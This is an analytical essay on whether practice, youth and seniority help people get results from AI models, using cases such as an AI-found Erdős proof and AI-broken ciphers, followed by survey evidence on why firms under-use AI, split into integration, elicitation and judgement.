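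Knowing when to give up is harder to learn. One developer got a working solution on the third request. Another spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and did it by hand. Both persisted, and only the outcomes make one decision look better than the other. Someone who has seen many such attempts may be better at judging the odds of success. They may also know that starting a new chat with a better first message can work better than a fourth correction, because a chatbot normally works from the whole conversation so far and a bad early idea can keep affecting its answers.

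Finally, people can learn quicker ways to check an answer. Three-quarters of the METR developers said they read every line of code AI wrote, and the group accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. In the recordings METR analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when AI was allowed. Some of that care was necessary because their projects had high standards. But Marta can check whether her program adds up a month's payments correctly by comparing its total with the bank statement, without reading the code.

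These lessons are plausible, and the developers' remarks show that people notice such things. But noticing them may not improve results. These developers had tens to hundreds of hours of experience with language models and still lost time.

### Practice against a better model

Most of the measured effects of practice are smaller than the effect of a better model, though the comparison is rough because the studies use different units. Only the picture experiment measures both on the same scale. In that experiment, adapting the prompts helped people using the new model about as much as the new model itself did, but barely helped people using the old one.

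For programming, METR's pilot found that people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. TFD estimates that the developer who gained most from AI in late 2025 needed about 75% of the time they would have needed without it, while the average developer needed 94%. The top developer's speedup was therefore about 1.25 times the average (0.94/0.75), but that figure reflects every difference between the two, including practice and the kind of work they did. The pilot's measure may overstate the better model's advantage, because if improvements to the script get harder to find as the hours pass, a slightly better result at the end can correspond to several hours of extra work.

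Upgrading is also much faster than six months of practice, some of which may be wasted when the model changes. When run on DALL-E 2, the prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3 were hardly better than the ones written for DALL-E 2, so at least part of what they had learned was specific to one model. Checking a total against a bank statement, however, works with any model. How much practice helps after an upgrade probably depends on how much of it went into habits like that rather than into learning the old model's quirks.

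## Do younger people get more out of models?

Most of the evidence for premise 4, that younger people have more skill with AI, consists of stories about individuals. A story can show that a young person without credentials got an important result from a model, but showing that young people do this more often than older people would require comparing the two groups and counting failures as well. The stories are still worth examining closely because their details show how much the person contributed.

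### A proof from one prompt

In April 2026, Liam Price, one of the two people who got the hypergraph solution, gave GPT-5.4 Pro another unsolved problem, number 1196 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another. For example, 6, 10 and 15 form a primitive set, but 6, 10 and 12 don't, because 6 divides 12. Erdős scored these sets by adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in the set. In 1966, he and two colleagues guessed that the highest possible score approaches 1 as the smallest number in the set grows.

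Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who proved a related Erdős conjecture in his 2022 doctoral thesis, had tried this one and got stuck. Scientific American reports that Price entered the problem on an idle Monday afternoon without knowing that history. "I didn't know what the problem was," he told the magazine.

A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem* quotes Price's prompt. Price told the model not to search the internet. He described the task as a test of how well it could craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", asked for a full proof or disproof, pasted in the problem, and ended by reminding it that the argument might need creative elements. He gave no hint of a method. The model reasoned for 80 minutes, then spent about 30 more writing up the result as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves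 a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

One reader of the thread thought the ban on searching mattered most, since a model that looked the problem up might conclude that it couldn't be solved. Another wondered whether the call for creativity had helped. Nobody in the discussion tested either idea by removing those sentences from the prompt. Other people tried the same prompt after the news was out. One got a claimed proof from the newer GPT-5.5 Pro in 17 minutes. Another got one in 20 minutes but couldn't tell whether it was right, and a third failed with the free version. No mathematician seems to have checked these proofs, but if they are correct, having the paid model mattered more than who used it. An AI researcher had given Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto their subscriptions.

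Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves, and that they "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) explains that mathematicians had started from Erdős's own framing, which used probability theory. The model took another route and needed less than a page.

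The new route is also easiest to explain with probability. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. Roughly, the process moves from a number to one of its divisors. For each prime p, or power of p, that divides the number n, the process divides n by it with probability log p / log n. From 12, it moves to 4 with probability 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each. These probabilities always add up to 1 because of a formula that was well known in neighbouring parts of mathematics.

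If the process starts from an enormous number, chosen at random in a suitable way, the chance that it ever lands on a particular large number *a* is close to 1/(*a* log *a*), which is exactly what *a* adds to Erdős's score. Every step leads to a divisor, so the process can't land on two members of the same primitive set. The chances for all the members therefore add up to about 1 at most, which is the limit Erdős guessed.

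The model's own version was much harder to follow. Lichtman called it "actually quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant, though he praised the argument itself as a "Book Proof", Erdős's term for a proof so elegant that God might have written it down. Barreto, the undergraduate, realised that the answer might be special and alerted the experts. Tao and Lichtman then shortened the proof. With Price, Barreto and four others, they used the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and a revised version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which mathematicians had long seen as a unifying result for the area.

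Price's contribution was to try the problem and notice that the answer looked right. He had put more work into problem 851, which by his account took more than 20 follow-up messages and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's reasoning. Castelvecchi (2026) points out in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that some of Price and Barreto's earlier solutions were less original and reused techniques from the existing literature.

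The case is weaker evidence about age than it looks. Lichtman had finished his doctorate only four years earlier, so the people who got stuck were not all veterans. They differed from Price mainly in their training. If anything misled them, it was a method that specialists learn, which a 23-year-old specialist might also have learned.

### Ciphers that amateurs can check

Amateurs had a larger group of successes in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter had been ignored in an online academic archive. The model broke the cipher in six hours, and Church says he needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. Other people used Anthropic's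 models. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

Church is young, but he also works with AI for a living, so his tool experience could explain his success just as well. Tomokiyo, who verified the solution, is a 58-year-old patent engineer. The report doesn't give the ages of the other solvers.

In another case, the user needed hardly any skill. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of how Carter Leffer got the model to break a message encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine. Leffer only asked it to see whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on a web page, which anybody could have done if they had thought to ask. The model picked the most promising message and tried many approaches before settling on a repeated place name that the message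 might contain. It then wrote software to simulate the machine and search for the key.

The historian Benjamin Breen offers a reason why ciphers suit amateurs so well. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he says that models do best when experts have already identified the problem, the data is online, writing code can help and, most important, a proposed solution can be proved right or wrong. Ciphers usually meet all these conditions. A wrong key normally produces gibberish instead of a readable message, so even a newcomer has a fair idea of whether the model has succeeded. Price had no such test for his proof, so he needed Barreto, who in turn needed Tao and Lichtman.

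Unlike Church, Breen is a professional historian. He used GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 to decode seventeenth-century letters and trace how alchemical knowledge spread. He expects the best results to come from historians working in groups with these models.

### The hobbyists of 2020

Hobbyists were also early to use one of the most important prompting techniques. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, records that GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, when asked directly. In July 2020, some early users, including players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon 2, got around this by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. To multiply 23 by 17, for example, the character might multiply 20 by 17, then 3 by 17, and add the results.

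This is essentially chain-of-thought prompting. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the best-known research paper on it came out 19 months after the paper that introduced GPT-3. The hobbyists were therefore about a year and a half ahead of most researchers, who didn't realise how much a model already in public use could do.

A user who had got GPT-3 to work in steps says, in the comments on one early post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that they almost quit several times.

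People dispute how much the hobbyists influenced later research. Some think the technique became popular only when models became good enough to benefit from it, regardless of who found it first. The academics also measured the gain on standard tests and across models of different sizes, which the hobbyists had not done. The episode supports the idea that heavy users notice things that researchers miss, which is closer to premise 3. It would support premise 4 only if the discoverers were younger than both the researchers and the other players who experimented and found nothing, but nobody recorded the players' ages.

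### A thousand hobbyists and twenty experts

These stories leave out the people who failed to solve a cipher, because newspapers don't report on them. A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 hobbyists and 20 experts each make 20 attempts at unsolved problems with the same model. The experts succeed on 0.2% of their attempts, twice the hobbyists' rate of 0.1%.

| | Hobbyists | Experts |
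|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 20 |
| Attempts in total | 20,000 | 400 |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Expected solutions | 20 | 0.8 |
| Expected solutions per person | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The hobbyists produce 25 times as many solutions as the experts, who have a 45% chance of producing none (0.998 to the power of 400). Each expert is twice as likely to succeed, but anybody following the news would conclude that hobbyists are better. To match the hobbyists' total, the experts would need to make 500 attempts each or be 50 times as good as the hobbyists.

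The same arithmetic applies to age. If 70% of the hobbyists are under 30 and age makes no difference, about 14 of their 20 solutions will come from people under 30. So a run of young solvers may show only that many young people are trying. Reporters also tend to mention age when it's surprising. "Amateur, 23, solves 60-year-old problem" is a better headline than one about a 55-year-old professor who used the same model.

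The successes are still valuable. If an organisation wants as many solutions as possible and can check them easily, having a thousand people try is a good plan, even if each of them is mediocre. But an employer can't use this to decide whom to hire.

### Beliefs that have gone out of date

Even without a good comparison, there might be reasons to expect young people to do better. Most interestingly, experienced people may rely on outdated beliefs about what models can do.

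In a February 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *Head of Claude Code*, Claude Code's creator Boris Cherny says that new people on his team, "even new grads", work in a more "AGI-forward" way than he does. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He seems to mean that they assume the model can do a job until it turns out that it can't.) His example is a memory leak, a fault that makes a program use more and more memory until it crashes. While Cherny was looking for the cause by hand with specialised debugging tools, a colleague asked Claude Code to find it. Claude took the same kind of memory snapshot that Cherny had taken, wrote a small tool to analyse it, and proposed a fix before Cherny had finished.

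Such a belief could last because people who hold it may never test it. Suppose it takes ten minutes to find out whether a model can do a job that would otherwise take three hours. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 6% (10/180). An engineer who remembers an old model failing at nearly everything might put the chance at 3% and not bother. If the real chance has risen to 60%, each attempt would save 98 minutes on average, but the engineer never finds out. A newcomer who guesses 30% tries the model straight away and finds out how well it works.

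But the belief in this example comes from using AI, and so does Cherny's. He is one of the most experienced users of these tools, and he blames his habits on having used older models for so long. If he is right, some experience with the tools does harm, which is a problem for premise 3. That harm would also have little to do with age. A 25-year-old who gave up on ChatGPT in 2023 might have more outdated beliefs to unlearn than a 60-year-old who first tried a model last month.

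The anecdote isn't about a young person either, as far as anyone can tell. Cherny describes the colleague only as newer to the team. In a December 2025 comment quoted in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, he tells the same story about "my coworker" and then discusses newer coworkers and new graduates in general. Anthropic's graduates may also not be typical, since the company presumably hires ones who are unusually good with its models.

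Cherny says that most weeks he has to remind himself that Claude can probably do a task. If a reminder is enough, experienced people can catch up quickly. Outdated beliefs also don't seem to outweigh the benefits of experience on average. In Anthropic's data, people who had used Claude for at least six months did slightly better than newer users, although those figures can't show how much they had learned.

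### Habits, spare time and reputation

A related idea is that fixed methods hold experts back. Tao's remark about the wrong turn supports this, but only for mathematicians working without a model. An expert using a model might pass the wrong turn on, for example by telling the model to begin with the standard first move. Researchers could test this by giving a model the problem alone a hundred times and the problem with that hint another hundred times. The hint might well make a difference, since in the quiz data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, the chatbots' replies got worse the further people strayed from the original wording of the question.

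In other cases, expert methods have helped. The Project Zero researchers modeled their scaffold on how human security researchers work, and it raised the scores of most models they tested. An expert can also choose not to give the model any expert guidance. Tao could have pasted in Price's prompt, and there is no reason to think it would have worked less well for him.

Spare time better explains the solved ciphers. Church spent some evenings on his letter. He told AFP that historians could have broken such ciphers with traditional methods, but that this takes a lot of time and they "have more important problems to solve". In mathematics, too, spending a long time on a hard problem can be risky for someone building a career. Lichtman's mentors advised him against working on the related conjecture, which took him four years.

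However, AI lets anyone make an attempt quickly. A professor can enter a prompt in five minutes, just as Price can. Retired people have more spare time than most 27-year-olds, and Tomokiyo has kept up his hobby alongside a career. If time is what matters, an employer could give people of any age a few hours a week to experiment.

The last idea is that young people have less reputation to lose. An unknown amateur who posts a faulty proof is soon forgotten, while a professor might worry about looking foolish. This is plausible, but there's hardly any direct evidence for it, and some well-known researchers have been open about how much they owe to AI. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on a new algorithm by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song for finding a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all its points with the lowest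 total weight. The problem had been open for decades. Khanna has worked on algorithms since the 1990s, and he and his coauthors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

### Junior consultants as teachers

Some organisations have acted on premise 4 by asking junior employees to teach AI to their managers. Katherine Kellogg, a professor at MIT Sloan, and colleagues studied this with Boston Consulting Group. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* reports that they interviewed 78 junior consultants with one or two years' experience in the job in July and August 2023. The consultants had just taken part in an experiment in which they used GPT-4 to advise a fictional clothing company on raising its revenue and profits.

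The interviewers asked whether using AI might cause difficulties with their managers, and how to deal with them. The consultants expected managers to worry that the output would be inaccurate, hard to explain or irrelevant. They proposed that managers review prompts and answers, that teams agree on when AI was reliable enough to use, and that users learn to check the results. Kellogg and colleagues compared these proposals with the advice of AI experts and found three weaknesses:

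- The consultants did not understand the technology deeply.
- They wanted to change how people worked, where experts would change the system, for example by choosing a model that links to its sources.
- They thought about single projects and overlooked what a whole firm or an AI developer could do.

MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024) lists some measures the researchers preferred, including a shared library of effective prompts, a display that shows how uncertain an answer is, and a system for reporting errors. VentureBeat's *Harvard, MIT and Wharton research reveals pitfalls of relying on junior staff* quotes the researchers' paper as concluding that the juniors "might not be the best source of expertise".

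That conclusion is reasonable, but Kellogg and colleagues judged the consultants' advice on managing risk, not how much they got out of GPT-4. They also didn't put the same questions to a group of managers, who might have given worse answers. The interviewers had asked about problems between juniors and their managers, and a consultant in the second year of the job has no say in how OpenAI documents its models, so it's not surprising that people talked about working habits and individual projects.

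The Decoder's *Study shows junior staff are not necessarily good AI teachers* notes that the consultants seemed to grasp the basic pitfalls and that their recommendations weren't necessarily wrong. It criticizes the consultants for relying too much on human judgement.

The consultants were young but had little experience with generative AI, so the study is good evidence that youth alone doesn't make someone an expert. It can't show how a young person with two years of heavy use would compare with an older colleague who had done the same. Today's junior employees have also had three more years to practise than the consultants had, and some used these tools throughout university.

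The study bears only slightly on the idea about reputation. Earlier research had found that the main obstacle to learning from juniors was that senior people felt their status was under threat. Kellogg and colleagues found that other obstacles were more important, but they interviewed only the juniors, who may not know when a manager feels threatened.

### Seniority, confidence and results

Recent surveys suggest that senior people now use AI more than their junior colleagues and feel more confident using it. *Enterprises are facing a “capability paradox” with AI skills* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a PA Consulting survey published in November. Senior leaders said they used AI 6.9 times a day on average, and 70% said it helped them do things they couldn't have done before. Entry-level and junior workers were less confident. *AI confidence gap opens between senior & junior staff* (Salivio, 2026)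 reports a similar gap in a July survey of 2,000 UK and US employees by the company TrustedTech. In the UK, 73% of decision-makers felt confident using AI at work, compared with 44% of junior employees.

These figures are evidence against the idea that senior staff refuse to use AI tools. They are weaker evidence about skill, because confidence is a poor guide to performance, as METR's first trial and the age-guessing experiment by Caplin and colleagues both showed. Senior leaders may also be more confident because they use AI for easier tasks, such as summarising a report, or because they chose the company's AI tools and want them to succeed. Junior employees might be less confident because they use AI for harder work or have seen more of its mistakes.

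Dean Collins of PA Consulting offers another explanation, which is that people with years of experience know "what good looks like", so they can question the model's answers and test their own thinking against the model. If that is right, seniority helps because it brings domain expertise. Anthropic's study of coding sessions supports this, since users who seemed to know the subject of a task succeeded far more often than novices. However, Anthropic didn't record users' ages or years of employment, so some of its experts may have been young.

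Experienced people can also have less room to improve with AI, as was probably true of the developers in METR's first trial. A junior developer might have saved more time with AI on the same project and still finished later than the experienced developers, so evidence about who gains more from AI doesn't show who gets better results.

Work on open problems shows that senior people's advantage lies in judging what the model produces. With the minimum spanning tree algorithm, the researchers' main task was to check and simplify the model's ideas, and Tao and Lichtman did much the same with Price's proof. A beginner can ask for a proof but often can't tell whether it's any good. Physics World reports that AI systems now produce new proofs faster than qualified people can check them. If checking limits progress, more young people entering prompts will mostly add to the backlog of unchecked proofs.

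Proof-checking programs such as Lean may offer a way around this. They can confirm that every step of a proof follows if someone translates it into a formal language, and AI is getting better at the translation. But as a commenter in the Hacker News thread objected, someone must still check that the formal version states the problem people wanted solved. That takes much less expertise than reading a long proof, though more than Price had.

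These examples have the same selection problem as the stories about amateurs, because nobody counts the professors who gave a model their favourite problem and got nothing useful.

### What a fair comparison would take

None of these studies compares young practitioners with experienced researchers on the same model, tasks and budget, and such a comparison may not exist yet. It would need at least four groups: younger and older people with a lot of practice, and younger and older people with very little. If younger people did better only because they had practised more, younger and older people with the same amount of practice would do equally well. Researchers should also ask each person when they last tried something they expected the model to fail at, because that would test Cherny's explanation separately from age.

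Famous open problems would be a bad choice because success would be too rare. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, with the usual standards of statistical confidence, would require about 23,500 attempts per group. With easier tasks, on which one group succeeds 25% of the time and the other 50%, about 55 attempts per group would be enough if each came from a different person. Undeciphered letters of moderate difficulty might work, as long as nobody has published the solutions. Solving one takes a few evenings and little knowledge of the subject, and the answers are easy to check.

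## How missing expertise limits what organisations get from models

The argument concludes that organisations under-use AI models and underestimate them because they lack skilled operators. Company surveys seem to agree, since "lack of expertise" is often among the top reasons firms give for not using AI. But that phrase covers three different shortages, and only one of them concerns elicitation:

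- Integration: people who can connect a model to the organisation's data and software.
- Elicitation: people who can get good work out of the model.
- Judgement: people who can tell whether the work is right.

### Four hundred supplier contracts

Suppose a furniture maker has 400 supplier contracts. Forty renew automatically on bad terms unless the company gives notice in time, and the company wants a model to find those forty.

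The contracts are scans in an old filing system, and the amendments are attachments in the inboxes of five buyers, one of whom has left. Someone has to turn the scans into text, match each amendment to its contract and get permission for the software to read everything. Without that person, employees paste in whatever documents they have, and the model works without the amendment that changed a notice period.

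Once the documents are available, how the buyer questions the model matters. A buyer who asks whether a contract "looks all right" will probably get a bland summary. A more practised buyer asks for the renewal date and the notice period, explains that amendments override the original, and has the model quote the sentence that supports each answer.

Somebody then has to judge the answers. The model might report a 90-day notice period correctly but count it back from the wrong date. A person who knows contracts would probably catch this, but someone who doesn't might trust the wrong answer or ignore a right one, as people did in the medical study by Bean and colleagues.

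The losses multiply. In this made-up calculation, the company starts out catching 10 of the 40 contracts:

| What the company improves | Contracts that reach the model | Bad terms the model then finds | Findings staff then act on | Caught, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| Integration | 90% | 60% | 70% | 15 |
| Elicitation | 60% | 90% | 70% | 15 |
| Judgement | 60% | 60% | 90% | 13 |
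| All three | 90% | 90% | 90% | 29 |

Hiring an excellent prompter raises the total from 10 to 15. A manager who sees only that total might conclude that the model is poor at reading contracts, even though it never received 16 of the 40. Of the two invented colleagues from earlier, Tom could probably build the connection and Marta could do the prompting, but the company would still want someone who knows contract law.

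The same three problems may explain why programmers adopted AI agents before other office workers. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026), a report on how its business customers use its products, points out that a codebase gives an agent clear context and that tests make its output easier to check. Much other office work comes with little context, is hard to specify and has no clear test of success.

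### Borrowed engineers

Few organisations seem to have got far with integration. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI*, found that 24% of German workplaces used generative AI in 2025. Of those, 90% used generally available models, only 16% used bought-in models trained on their own data, and 6% had developed a model themselves, according to *Art des betrieblichen Einsatzes von KI* (2026) by IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. These figures probably understate integration a little, because a firm can let a general model search its files without training it on them.

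Some AI companies place their own engineers with large customers to build these connections, a job usually called forward-deployed engineering. Travelers, an American insurer, may be an example. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* (2026) describes a claims assistant that Travelers "built with OpenAI". It answers questions about policies, gathers the details of an accident and creates the claim in the insurer's systems. Travelers expects it to handle about 100,000 calls in its first year. OpenAI doesn't specify how much of the work its engineers did, and "with OpenAI" could just mean with its models.

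Engineers are expensive, so an AI company is unlikely to lend them to customers who could easily do the work themselves. Lending them is therefore decent evidence of a shortage of expertise, mainly in integration. But it also helps the company win large contracts, learn what customers want and make it harder for them to switch to a competitor, so the company might do it even for a customer with plenty of good engineers. Better evidence would be whether the customer can maintain and extend the system alone after the borrowed engineers leave.

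### Why firms say they don't use AI

In 2025, 70.31% of EU firms that had considered AI but weren't using it cited a lack of expertise as a reason, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, explains that firms that had considered AI but weren't using it made up 11.1% of EU firms with at least ten people. Those citing a lack of expertise made up 7.76% of all firms that size.

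About 20% of EU firms used AI. Roughly 69% neither used it nor had ever considered it, and the survey didn't cover their reasons.

The US Census Bureau asks a much broader group, businesses that neither use AI nor plan to in the next six months. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) gives the results for one state, where AI use is close to the national average. Of the businesses in this group, 63% said AI didn't apply to them, 22% lacked knowledge of it and 6% lacked skilled staff. They made up about 56% of the state's businesses, so the last two figures come to about 12% and 3% of all businesses in the state.

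*Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026), a survey report by the German institute IAB, found that about two-thirds of workplaces didn't use AI in the second half of 2025. Of those, 88% saw no suitable use for it, around a third cited a lack of knowledge, and around a third cited a lack of specialists.

| Survey | Who answered | AI has no use here | Missing knowledge or skills |
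|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | Firms that had considered AI but didn't use it | 18% (2% of all firms) | 70% (8% of all firms) |
| North Carolina, winter 2025–26 | Firms with no AI and no plans for it | 63% (36% of all firms) | Knowledge 22%, staff 6% (12% and 3% of all firms) |
| Germany, late 2025 | Workplaces without AI | 88% (59% of all workplaces) | About a third for each (22% of all workplaces) |

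The results look contradictory mainly because the surveys covered different groups. Eurostat asked only firms that had considered using AI, which leaves out most of those that see no use for it. Among all firms, between one in twelve and one in five report a lack of knowledge or specialists.

The UK's figures fall within that range. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics found that a lack of expertise had delayed AI adoption at around 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Among firms with ten or more employees, 41% reported no barriers in the previous three months.

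Two other surveys also found that missing skills were a main barrier, but neither shows how common the problem is among all firms. A euro-area study reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) found that missing skills were the most common barrier among firms that used AI little or not at all. Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, surveyed more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Skills gaps were among the main obstacles, along with lack of time and maintenance costs, but the sample wasn't representative.

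All these surveys depend on what managers know. A manager who doesn't know what models can do may sincerely answer that the firm has no use for them. The furniture maker would give that answer if nobody there had thought of the contracts, and the survey would then record its lack of expertise as a lack of need.

IAB tried to check this by estimating how much of each workplace's work AI could affect or speed up. Among workplaces not using AI, 85% of those with the most potential saw no use for it, compared with 91% of those with the least. IAB finds this small difference remarkable. Part of the explanation is that most workplaces that saw a use for AI had already adopted it, so they weren't counted among the non-users. In the high-potential group, 41% already used AI, compared with 13% in the low-potential group. When users are included, about 50% of high-potential workplaces saw no use for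 AI (85% of the 59% not using it), compared with 79% of low-potential ones. Managers' answers therefore track AI's usefulness better than the first comparison suggests, though some of the high-potential workplaces that saw no use for it are probably wrong.

AI adoption is also rising faster than anyone could train a new generation of experts. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% a year earlier, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release from the national statistics office, Destatis. Many of the new adopters must have found a use for AI that their existing staff could manage. But these figures don't measure how much each firm uses AI. A firm where one person translates emails with a chatbot counts as a user, just like one that has rebuilt its purchasing department around AI.

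### Uneven use of the same tools

AI use within organisations is patchy. ONS reports that only 10% of UK firms that use AI use it extensively, and that more than half of employees use it in their daily work at only 15% of them. Technopolis Group, which helped carry out DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* for the UK government, reports that an average of 30% of staff in organisations with AI used it.

OpenAI has more detailed data from its customers' use of its products. Its report *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) says that workers at the 95th percentile of use send six times as many messages as the median worker. For coding tasks, the ratio is 17, according to LeadDev. These figures pool users across customers and may compare a programmer at a bank with a receptionist at a hotel, so much of the difference could come from people's jobs.

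Companies also differ in how much output they get from models. OpenAI ranks its customers each month by how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes) they generate per active user. In June 2026, firms in the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many as firms in the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. An earlier 2026 edition of the analysis, which compared firms at the 95th percentile with typical ones, found a gap of 3.5 times. The number of messages explained only 36% of that gap. The rest came from more output per message, which OpenAI attributes to more complex requests with richer context.

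OpenAI presents this as some firms pulling ahead because they use the same models better. But OpenAI sells AI, so it benefits when customers believe they should use more of it. Sorting firms by usage also guarantees a gap between the top and the middle, and that gap could widen just because some firms start using agents, which generate far more text per task than a chatbot.

More importantly, tokens measure consumption. A skilled buyer might find a renewal clause with one precise request, while a colleague who has four long, useless conversations about the same contract would look like the more advanced user by token count. OpenAI admits that tokens are an imperfect measure of value. *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies*, an article on the German technology site heise online, criticises the 2025 report for relating time savings to credits, a unit of usage that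 outsiders can't verify.

In the top firms, 21% of weekly users use plugins, which can connect a model to company data and software, compared with 9% in typical firms. In the top firms, 19% use "skills", which are reusable instructions for a task, compared with 3% in typical firms. A skill written by one good prompter can help many colleagues who have never learned to prompt. But even in the top firms, only about a fifth of weekly users use each feature.

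OpenAI's data doesn't show how much people's results would differ on the same task, however many customers it covers. A company could measure this by giving fifty employees the same ten contracts and the same model, then checking their answers against a lawyer's.

### Money, data, rules and checking

Skilled people may get little from a model for reasons that have nothing to do with their skill.

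Budget seems to be a fairly small obstacle, at least for getting started. Depending on firm size, between 7% and 14% of UK firms told ONS that cost had held them back. Among EU firms with more than 250 employees, 5.51% cited cost and 10.32% cited missing expertise, according to Euronews (2026). Only 45% of German workplaces using generative AI had spent any money on it in the previous financial year. But integration costs much more than a chatbot subscription, and money and expertise are partly interchangeable. The furniture maker, for example, might say it can't find an engineer when the salary it offers is too low to attract one.

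Even a good engineer can fail if the data is bad. For example, if a departed buyer's inbox no longer exists, nobody can connect a model to the amendments in it. About a third of German workplaces without AI said their data was missing or inadequate, and about a third said their IT systems were incompatible. Manufacturers reported these technical obstacles much more often than service firms did.

Rules about access and liability are another reason. Roughly a third of German non-users cited legal uncertainty and data protection together, most often in finance and health care. In Eurostat's narrower group, more than half cited each of them. A confidentiality clause in a supplier contract, for example, may forbid the company to share the contract with an outside AI provider. Better prompting won't help with that, but a lawyer might, so some of the legal uncertainty comes from a shortage of legal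 expertise.

The time it takes to check a model's answers may matter more than the surveys suggest. Suppose a lawyer needs 40 minutes to review a contract. If the model quotes a renewal clause, checking that the clause exists takes two minutes. But if the model reports that there is no such clause, the only sure way to check is to read the whole contract, which takes nearly the full 40 minutes. The lawyer then saves time only by accepting some risk of a missed clause. That risk may be acceptable for an unimportant contract but not for one with the company's main timber supplier. A firm that declines to use the model for the supplier's contract could be making a sensible decision, even though it would look like under-use to an outsider.

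Employees may also keep good methods to themselves. A buyer who has cut a day's work to an hour can keep the seven hours saved by saying nothing, while telling the manager might only bring more contracts to handle. Such secrecy is hard to measure. ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms reported using it, but this gap is not a reliable measure of unofficial use. Large firms are more likely to use AI and employ more people, so the share of workers at firms with AI will exceed the share of firms even if nobody hides anything.

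American data largely avoids that problem because the same firms answered both questions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the Census survey, which about 117,000 businesses answered (a response rate of around 10%). It found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing, while 23% had workers who used it for their tasks. So in at least 5% of firms, employees used AI although the firm had no formal use of it. The firms knew about this use, since they reported it, and the survey can't count any further use that managers don't know about.

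### When the people who decide don't use the tools

An organisation can have good operators and still get little from them if other people control what they need. Suppose Marta can write the prompts but needs approval from the head of purchasing, the IT manager, the lawyer and the finance director to use the contract archive. Even if none of the four seemed particularly hostile to AI and each approved 80% of good proposals, only 41% would get all four approvals (0.8 to the fourth power), assuming they decided independently.

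Seniority makes this worse if senior people rely on outdated beliefs about what models can do, or judge a proposal by the rank of the person who makes it. They also take the blame if the model misses a clause, while the time saved mostly benefits someone else. So even managers who use AI every day, as many senior leaders now say they do, have a reason to be cautious.

The evidence for this is indirect. In IAB's *Determinanten der Wahrscheinlichkeit, generative KI im Betrieb zu nutzen* (2026), workplaces less than five years old were 14 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than those over 25 years old, after controlling for other measured characteristics. Younger organisations may have fewer layers of approval, but they also have fewer old filing systems. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) links AI use in American start-ups to younger owners, but also to more educated and more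 experienced ones. Its data are from 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and owners of start-ups seldom need anyone's approval.

Large firms are more likely to use AI, but they don't necessarily use it more extensively. In Germany, 73% of firms with at least 250 people use AI, compared with 33% of those with 10 to 49, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026). A large firm counts as a user even if only one department has a use for AI. Among UK firms that use AI, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees use it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. This fits the idea that approvals slow adoption, since large organisations usually have more layers of management. However, two enthusiasts are enough to make a five-person firm an extensive user, and large firms were often unsure how to answer.

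ONS also found that firms with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt AI, so management can speed adoption as well as block it. Nobody appears to have compared organisations where senior managers made the decisions about AI with similar ones where regular users did, so the claim that seniority slows adoption is plausible but largely untested.

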